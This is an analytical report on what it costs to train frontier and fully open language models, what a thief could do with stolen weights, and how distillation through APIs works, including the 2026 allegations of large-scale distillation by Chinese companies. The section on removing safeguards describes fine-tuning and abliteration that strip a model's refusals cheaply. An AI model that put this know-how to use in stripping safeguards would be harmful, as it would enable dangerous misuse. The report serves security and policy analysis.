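The larger saving is in research that the $2.75 million excludes. The institute developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. It doesn't give a price for that work, but *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose training data, illustrates how such costs accumulate. *LinMix* trained thousands of models with 30 million to 100 million parameters, many using the OLMo 2 design, to predict which data mixtures would work for larger models. The paper's experiments used about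 34,000 chip-hours, and it estimates that the whole project used 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters from the Swiss AI Initiative, shows the resources a larger run requires. *Apertus* (2025) gives its training compute as 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, close to the rule-of-six estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The team thinks a well-prepared rerun, including those overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The team has also published its training recipes and its modified version of the training software, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

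Pretraining Olmo 3 took 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing each model's FLOP by its chip-hours gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour for both Olmo 3 and Apertus. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs a little under $2 million. The hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so one successful pretraining run would cost about $11 million. The real figure might be higher, because a mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than the simpler designs of Olmo 3 and Apertus.

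Small models are far cheaper to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model trained on consumer graphics cards for about $6,900, and estimates the cost of reproducing two other models with published recipes, OLMoE and SmolLM3.

| Model | Parameters | Chip-hours | Approximate cost | Basis for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test model in *LinMix* | 1 billion | 233 | $470 | $2 per chip-hour |
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 22,514 | $6,900 | Its developers' figure |
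| OLMoE | 7 billion, 1 billion active | Not given | $200,000 | Estimate in *Puro-2B* |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Not given | $719,000 | Estimate in *Puro-2B* |
| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | 1.38 million | $2.75 million | Its developers' figure |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 6 million | $12 million | $2 per chip-hour, main run only |

A university lab could pay for the first two, and a well-funded start-up could pay for any of them. Widder, Whittaker and West's argument is therefore weak for small models but gets stronger as models grow.

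Few people have a reason to retrain a large model from the start when the weights are free, and no outside group appears to have published a complete rerun of the largest Olmo 3. Researchers reuse parts of the release instead. Someone who wants to test a different final data mixture can start from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. The institute (Ai2) trained on its own final mixture in two runs on 512 chips each, which took about a day and a half and comes to less than $75,000. Others need only the design or the code, which is how *LinMix* uses OLMo 2. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which Ai2 released in November 2026 for researchers with modest compute.

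### Why fully open models trail the best open-weight ones

In September 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) called them the largest fully open models in history and said that all six came with their code and training data. But the largest model's card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, at first listed only the final checkpoint as available and said that the data and training code would follow. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, has more than seven times as many parameters as the largest K2 Horizon model.

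Among models of similar size, the gap is much smaller and sometimes disappears. The developers of K2 Horizon report in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that their 7-billion-parameter model beats similar open-weight models on most tests. AMD's engineers make a comparable claim in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* for a model with 2.8 billion active parameters. The Allen Institute compared Olmo 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen 3, an open-weight model that also has 32 billion parameters:

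| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

The developers made all these comparisons themselves, and developers work hardest on the tests they track. For the base model, the institute also set aside a few tests until after release, and Olmo 3 did worse on these. It scored 21.8 on a set of programming problems, while Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model of the same size, scored 40.3. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, Olmo 3 scored 49.7 and Qwen 2.5 scored 61.1.

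Compute probably explains most of the difference between the largest fully open and open-weight models. Qwen 3 trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3, which means about six times the compute for models of the same size. Fully open developers don't seem to use compute less efficiently. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the Allen Institute compared models by test performance and pretraining compute, and none did better than OLMo 2 with the same compute or less. LLM360's *K2* presents an earlier fully open model that its developers say outperformed Llama 2 70B with 35% less compute.

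But more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Apertus had more than six times the pretraining compute of Olmo 3, yet its base model scored 39.7 on the institute's mathematics tests, against 61.9 for Olmo 3. In programming, it scored 23.3 against 39.7. The Swiss team designed Apertus to handle many languages and comply with the law, which may have lowered its scores on tests of English, mathematics and code.

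Legal limits on sharing data could affect every fully open developer. A company that publishes only weights can train on text it has no right to redistribute, and outsiders may never learn what it used. A developer that wants to publish its dataset must leave such text out or publish a description instead. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative warns that requiring open developers to publish their data would put them at a disadvantage to secretive ones.

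The institute's results offer some indirect evidence for this. On multiple-choice science questions, all the fully open base models in its main comparison scored below 76, even one with 70 billion parameters, while most of the open-weight models scored between 80 and 84. If compute were the only problem, the larger fully open models should have done clearly better than the smaller ones. On mathematics, where developers can more easily generate and publish practice material, the 70-billion-parameter model beat every open-weight model in the table. This pattern fits the explanation that unshareable text matters. It would also appear if open-weight developers had simply trained more on exam questions, and outsiders can't check that without their data.

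A developer can often publish expert data legally but has little commercial reason to. If it pays specialists to write examples and then releases them, its competitors get them for free. The Allen Institute publishes its post-training data, but there is no way to compare it with the data Alibaba or Moonshot keeps private. Qwen 3's lead on graduate-level science could come from better expert data, more pretraining or both.

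The effect of staff is even harder to measure. *Olmo 3* lists 67 authors, about 30 of them core contributors, so the institute is not tiny. The team says the theory of post-training is less developed, so it had to find good settings by experiment. People who have done this many times at a larger company may need fewer attempts, and others can't get that experience from a download.

Full publication also makes it hard to stay ahead. When the Allen Institute finds a better way to mix training data, Alibaba can read the recipe and combine it with its own unpublished methods, but the institute can't read those. Even if a fully open model took the lead, competitors could use everything in it for their next training run.

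## If the weights leak

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets a much better model than the Allen Institute gives away, though with far less accompanying material. The thief also avoids the cost of training. For the hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, the final pretraining run alone would cost about $11 million. What the thief can do with the weights depends on their chips and skills, but some of the most worrying uses need little of either.

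### Running the model

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. A common server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of this memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. At 8 bits per weight, the hypothetical model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and leaves 128, or 16 per chip.

That is very little, because the chips must also store intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress. AMD reports that when Kimi K3 runs on eight AMD chips, one million-token conversation takes up about 15.5 gigabytes on each chip. If the hypothetical model used memory as efficiently as Kimi K3, one such conversation would leave almost no room for temporary calculations or other users.

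In practice, the model needs two servers. The older Kimi K2 also has 1 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 H200 chips as the smallest workable cluster. Storing the weights at 4 bits cuts the requirement back to one server. A later version, K2.6, needs about 640 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

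At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for Olmo 3, 16 chips cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. Many companies and criminal groups could afford that.

The skill needed to use stolen weights depends on what else the thief took. An open-weight release normally includes a configuration file that describes the architecture, and often working code, but a stolen file might contain only the weights. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, points out that such a file usually lists every block of weights with its size and often a descriptive name, which reveals much of the design. Trial and error could fill in some standard details. For a model with many new ideas, one contributor guesses that working out the design would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, a range so wide that it mostly reflects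 uncertainty. The same contributor expects a thief who can reach the weights to get important parts of the code as well.

Even with public weights and code, running a very large model takes experienced engineers. According to the *Kimi K3* setup instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to customers, two mismatched settings on AMD chips can corrupt the output without an error message.

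Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs its own chips. A thief with 160 chips can run ten two-server copies of the hypothetical model, while a developer with 160,000 can run ten thousand. The developer also pays less per answer. With a mixture of experts, a small cluster spends much of its time fetching weights for very few tokens. A large cluster can combine requests from many users so that each expert processes many tokens at once. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes a deployment on 128 H200 chips, gives this as a reason to use more chips than the minimum.

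### Removing the safeguards

Developers of commercial models apply filters, monitoring and account bans on their own servers, so these safeguards do not affect a stolen copy. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps this behavior, but anyone who holds the weights can train it away.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company gave the model a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

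Others have done it for a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model. In an evaluation submitted in April 2026, researchers from several institutions spent less than $500 on compute to retrain Kimi K2.5, another model with about 1 trillion parameters, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary, adds that one person needed about ten hours and reduced refusals from 100% to 5%. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China gives a higher figure, "a few thousand dollars in compute", for a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

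Smaller models require even less. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes software that automates abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests and can take only a few minutes. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 6,000 models altered in this way, up from about 600 in 2024. The head of a security company told the reporter that a $400 laptop is enough, though that can't apply to models that need a server full of chips.

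Developers have not yet found a reliable way to stop people who have a model's weights from defeating its safeguards. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models in 2026 and defeated the safeguards of all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. There is no obvious reason to expect a stolen closed model to resist better, because its developer probably relied in part on protections that run on its servers and are not in the weights.

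### Specialising, shrinking and improving it

Making a model better at a particular task is harder than stopping it from refusing. Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had perhaps several million dollars to spend on compute, good software for reinforcement learning and specialist data, but who could not train such a model from scratch. In biology, they trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it examples written with experts.

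The altered model did better than before, but not dramatically. It beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one biology test and did worse on all the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, which had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish a limit on what an attacker could do with a stronger model.

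A holder can also use the weights to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Distillation works through an API too, but a customer normally sees only the token the model chose, or at most a few of the likeliest alternatives. Someone with the weights can see the probability of every token in the vocabulary. After "The bridge was made of", the large model might give "steel" 50%, "stone" 25% and "wood" 15%, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The small model can learn all of these proportions from a single example. In training, it minimises

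L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the large model's probability for token v, q(v) is the small model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training on the chosen token alone would set p to 1 for that token and 0 for all others, which throws away most of this information.

Suppose the holder trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of existing text. The large model has to process each token once, which takes 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 10²³ FLOP. Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. At Olmo 3's price and efficiency, the two together cost about $270,000. The holder would need experience of pretraining on a modest scale. They would also have to calculate the large model's token probabilities during training or save only the largest ones, because the complete set would fill 250 petabytes with a vocabulary of 125,000 tokens and two bytes per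 probability.

The most ambitious option is to continue training the original model. Training it on another trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $550,000 of compute. But training every weight needs far more memory than running the model, because the chips must also store how each weight should change and a record of its recent changes. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for the hypothetical model, which would fill at least 114 H200 chips before counting working space. People removing safeguards can avoid most of this extra memory by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the originals unchanged.

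More training can make a model usefully better. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further post-training K3. The new version has the same number of parameters and scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial exams. Moonshot had its own data, code and staff for this, and a thief would have to supply all three.

| Use of the hypothetical model's weights | Compute | Skill and other inputs |
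|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 16 chips, about $32 an hour | Engineers who have served large models; more work if the code is missing |
| Remove safeguards | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | One skilled person for a day or two |
| Specialise it | Up to several million dollars | Reinforcement learning experience and specialist data |
| Distil it into an 8-billion-parameter model | About $270,000 | A small pretraining team |
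| Train it on another trillion tokens | About $550,000, on well over 100 chips | A strong training team and good new data |

### What the weights leave out

Anyone who has the weights can learn a good deal about the architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reads Kimi K3's layout from its published configuration file. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention that takes less computation and summarises earlier text in a fixed amount of memory, while the other 24 can access all of the earlier text. A competitor could copy this arrangement, but the file doesn't show which other arrangements Moonshot tried, why it rejected them or how it kept training stable.

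The training data is harder to recover. The hypothetical model's pretraining text is about 80 times the size of its weights, so the weights can't contain all of it, although models sometimes repeat passages from their training text. The smaller datasets used in later training are a more promising target. Morris, Yin and colleagues (*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, 2025) tried to find substitutes for them.

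Their method needs two sets of weights, one from before the later training and one from after it. Subtracting one from the other shows the direction in which training moved the model. The researchers then take a large collection of public text, let the final model label it, and calculate how training on each passage would move the original weights. They choose passages one at a time, so that the combined movement points as nearly as possible in the right direction. If θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ the final weights and u(x) the change that passage x would cause, they look for the set of passages that maximises

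Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The method was tested by training new models on the passages it selected. On a task of sorting news articles into four categories, a model trained on randomly chosen passages was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 80.1% for one trained on the selected passages and 88.3% for one trained on the real data. The method did less well on a task with 14 categories, where selection raised accuracy from 40% to 60% but training on the real data gave 88%.

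So the weights reveal something about the training data, but the method finds only a substitute for it. In a separate test on web documents, the selected passages produced a much better model than random ones but were hardly closer to the original text by the researchers' measure. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, and each dataset had only 10,000 short examples. Extending this to the expert data behind a frontier model would be much harder, particularly for a thief with only the final weights. The method can only select passages from a public collection, and specialists write expert data because nothing like it exists there.

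Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if a company trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief might also get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A reader replied that current models probably weren't trained on such material. That depends on what each company does with the versions it keeps for its own staff, which outsiders don't know.

A thief also doesn't get the developer's next model. The developer still has the people, methods and chips that produced the stolen model and will probably release a better one within months, so the methods keep their value longer than the weights.

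### Two leaks and many lawful copies

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published a paper and the code for running the models, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Anyone could then download the largest model, which Meta had spent about three weeks training on 2,048 chips.

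Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In mid-March, a Stanford team presented Alpaca, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. The team had collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and trained LLaMA on them for three hours on eight chips, spending less than $600 in total. By the end of the month, researchers mostly from Californian universities had made Vicuna by training LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

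Some of this did not depend on the leak, since university teams could get the weights from Meta legally and everyone had the paper and code. The leak mainly brought in people who could not have applied for access. LLaMA also shows that others can easily post-train a base model if they have good examples for it to imitate.

In the second case, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face in late January 2024, and others noticed that it answered much like Mistral's commercial models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so it is also an example of what a skilled company can do with someone else's weights. The leaked files were compressed, but users soon converted them to a form they could train further. Mistral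 released a stronger model, Mistral Large, about four weeks later, and the leak doesn't seem to have done the company much harm.

Neither model was the best of its time, and neither leak required an elaborate break-in. The legal use of Chinese open-weight models gives a better idea of what capable companies could do with strong weights. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026, Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, confirmed it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. An employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute in the final model, and Anysphere's own training for the rest. Wallace and colleagues mention signs that Perplexity's research tool was DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing added.

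The House Homeland Security Committee investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash over such models. It found that American companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems. Companies can also quickly adapt them for other purposes. Abliteration, a Californian start-up, built a model on GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed and put it on sale a month after the Chinese release, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

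These companies had documentation, a licence and often help from the original developer. A thief would have none of that, but the technical work would be much the same.

### Few known thefts

Alper reported for Reuters in October 2026 that few thefts of model weights are publicly known, while there are many reports of Chinese companies training on American models' outputs (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, had just written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about their defences and every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights. He believes a theft of weights by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click.

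The lack of known cases is good evidence that nobody has published the weights of a recent frontier model, because people would notice within days, as they did with LLaMA and miqu. It is also fairly good evidence that nobody sells public access to a stolen model. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects.

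It is much weaker evidence about theft by states. A government that uses a stolen model on its own servers has good reason to keep the theft secret. The company may never notice that someone copied the file, or may notice and prefer not to tell customers and investors. Most of the major state attacks that RAND's experts knew about also stayed secret. Khanna's letters could bring out some cases, but only ones that companies have detected.

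### Who gains most

Banerjee, in what he calls a hastily written post, argues that a thief would struggle to make money from a stolen model. Without a large developer's chips and volume of customers, the thief could not match the developer's price. If the model was unreleased, the developer could respond by releasing it. The thief would also learn little about how to build the next model. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, a rival could download one of those instead.

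A start-up that wants a strong base model now has little reason to risk prison by using leaked weights, since it could use a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office tasks.

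But Banerjee's argument mostly concerns selling the stolen model openly. A dishonest company could use it privately to write training examples, grade answers or train a smaller model, and customers would struggle to detect this. A company well behind the frontier that already had chips and a training team would gain the most. A leading laboratory would gain less, since its own model is about as good. In either case, employees would have to know about the theft, and any of them could report it.

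States have less reason to worry about price or lawsuits. They may want a model for surveillance, weapons research or hacking, and they can remove any refusals that get in the way. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be especially valuable if it speeds up AI research. He imagines one that makes its developer's research five times faster, which a lagging country could steal and use to catch up. But Khanna's "single click" overstates the effect, because a country with few advanced chips could run only a few copies, and its research would speed up much less than if it had all of the developer's chips. A few copies may be enough for a targeted hacking operation, though.

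Criminals also gain from a model that doesn't refuse, but they can increasingly get one without stealing it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. The committee also cites public reports that the hackers who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

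A stolen model is therefore useful to criminals mainly until an equally good open one appears. Even a few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because companies use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. A stolen copy of OpenAI's Astra, for example, would give attackers abilities that OpenAI withholds from ordinary customers.

Most criminal groups probably couldn't steal such a model from a well-defended company, but they could rent the 16 chips needed to run it if a more capable thief sold or published the weights.

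## If only a model's outputs can be collected

A competitor who can't get a model's weights can usually still buy its answers. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Large developers often distil their own models. Toner gives the example of Google, which makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. The arguments in 2026 are about companies distilling a rival's model without permission. How much a competitor gains from this depends largely on how much of the teacher's ability a student can learn from text alone.

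### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), working at Google, introduced the method under the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress a large, slow network, or the average of several networks, into one small enough to serve many users. They observed that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain information that an ordinary label leaves out. Given a picture of a BMW, a network may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times greater than the one it assigns to "carrot".

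A student can barely learn from such probabilities when they are close to zero, so Hinton and colleagues first bring them closer together. A network gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the teacher is given a handwritten 2 and assigns a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. Raising the temperature to 20 is equivalent to taking the twentieth root of each probability and rescaling them to add up to 1. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, their probabilities would become 54%, 27% and 19%. The student can learn from these probabilities that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

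Training then goes like this:

1. The teacher processes an example at a high temperature, which gives the probabilities p.
2. The student processes the same example at the same temperature, which gives q, and at temperature 1, which gives r.
3. The training code adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss L, and moves on to the next example.

L = α · T² · (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − α) · (−log r_correct)

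The first part gets smaller as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The second part rewards the student for giving the correct answer, when that answer is known. The number α sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the emphasis on the first part. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which weaken the first part's effect on the student's weights roughly in proportion to 1/T². When T and α are both 1, the formula becomes the simpler loss given earlier for distilling from stolen weights.

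On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 with distillation. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples, and it still missed only 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test. Most of these errors came from a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, and after the researchers corrected that number it missed only 14. They chose the correction using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the student had clearly learned a lot about 3s from the teacher's outputs for other digits.

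### Learning from the teacher's text

API customers seldom get these probabilities. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares defences against distillation, notes that student models trained through an API have to learn from the outputs alone. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that many providers restricted access to token probabilities after researchers used them to extract parts of models.

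A developer who distils through an API therefore collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It usually throws out the bad ones, for example by checking solutions to mathematics problems. It then trains a student, normally a model that has already been through pretraining, to predict the saved answers one token at a time:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it. This is the same loss as in ordinary training on text, except that another model wrote the text.

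Text outputs lack much of the information that the student gets in Hinton's version. In the earlier example, the teacher continued "The bridge was made of" with "steel" half the time and "stone" a quarter of the time. A student trained on one answer gets only one of those words, such as "steel". Repeating the prompt many times would recover some of the missing information, because about a quarter of the answers would be "stone", but the customer pays for every repeat. One practical advantage of text is that the student can split it into tokens differently from the teacher.

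Written-out reasoning makes up for much of the loss. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which shows a student almost nothing about how to solve the next one, but the student can learn from every token of the reasoning behind it, and there may be thousands. Libon and colleagues call this reasoning an especially rich training signal because it teaches the student how to break down a problem.

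Solutions written by people are often less useful for this. A reasoning model writes down the steps in which it checks its work or reconsiders an approach, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first well-known reasoning model, argues that people tend to leave those steps out.

A student model trained on another model's reasoning and finished solutions also gets the results of a long trial-and-error search without having to repeat it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. The training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

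### What a student learns

Early results were discouraging, except in human ratings. After Alpaca and Vicuna had made distillation look easy, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal or better.

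But the imitations did no better than the base models on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem-solving, and sometimes did worse, however much imitation data the researchers added. The crowd workers had mostly been rating style. One imitation, for example, answered a technical question with the same layout as ChatGPT, from the opening overview to the closing summary, but got the content completely wrong.

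Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked far better. When the researchers trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about facts in Wikipedia, its accuracy on such questions came close to ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model also helped more than adding general conversations to the training data. The researchers concluded that imitation could not close a large gap in underlying ability, at least without a dataset closer in size to those used for pretraining.

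Two years later, DeepSeek got much better results with stronger students and written-out reasoning. It collected about 800,000 samples while developing R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 were reasoning samples and the other 200,000 covered writing and similar tasks. DeepSeek used the samples to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of the larger students beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, at programming and mathematical reasoning.

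DeepSeek also tried applying reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion parameters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, by DeepSeek's account, the distilled students did better than the small models it trained this way. So a company with a modest model may gain more by training it on a strong teacher's solutions than by applying reinforcement learning to it directly. However, DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all of its reasoning, while customers of OpenAI or Anthropic normally can't see all of the reasoning of the models they use.

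The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to. The R1 student models had already learned a lot in pretraining, and DeepSeek trained them mostly on reasoning, which then improved. Neither experiment suggests that a weak model can acquire a strong model's general knowledge from a small number of answers.

The quality of the reasoning matters too. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to rewrite a teacher model's reasoning so that it is worse training data for students. Students trained on the rewritten reasoning got worse, even two that were already capable. If students learned only the habit of writing long answers, rewriting the reasoning would probably have done much less harm.

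### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

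Almost four-fifths of the exchanges came from MiniMax, a start-up that was preparing a new model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. It allegedly used Claude partly as a grader, to score answers against a marking scheme during reinforcement learning. Unlike an example, a grader lets the student model try its own solutions and learn which ones work. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude write out reasoning for finished answers.

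Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, the company told American lawmakers that Alibaba was behind more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, says these exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June. It puts the total for all four companies at 44.8 million or more, and notes that nobody has independently verified the counts.

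Other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' outputs, and Google reported a rise in attempts to do the same with Gemini. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* brings these disclosures together and argues for sanctions.

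In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation.

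The advisory's list of the teachers that DeepSeek used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025 is puzzling. It includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025. But o1, the model that R1 seemed to match, isn't on the list.

The timing of the claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more plausible, but it also limits what distillation could have done. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot presented K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used the data only in the last weeks of K3's training.

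Much of the evidence for distillation in China is public. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and improve training examples in languages other than Chinese. Because researchers published this work openly, it is good evidence that the practice is common, but it provides little evidence about the fraudulent accounts.

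### How much text the campaigns produced

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published exactly how many tokens the exchanges contained. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion. That is 0.16% of the 20 trillion tokens used to pretrain the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model. The table applies the same average to each company.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Share of 20 trillion | Main targets |
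|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.0015% | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.034% | Reasoning with tools, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 26 billion | 0.13% | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 58 billion | 0.29% | Reasoning with tools, software engineering |

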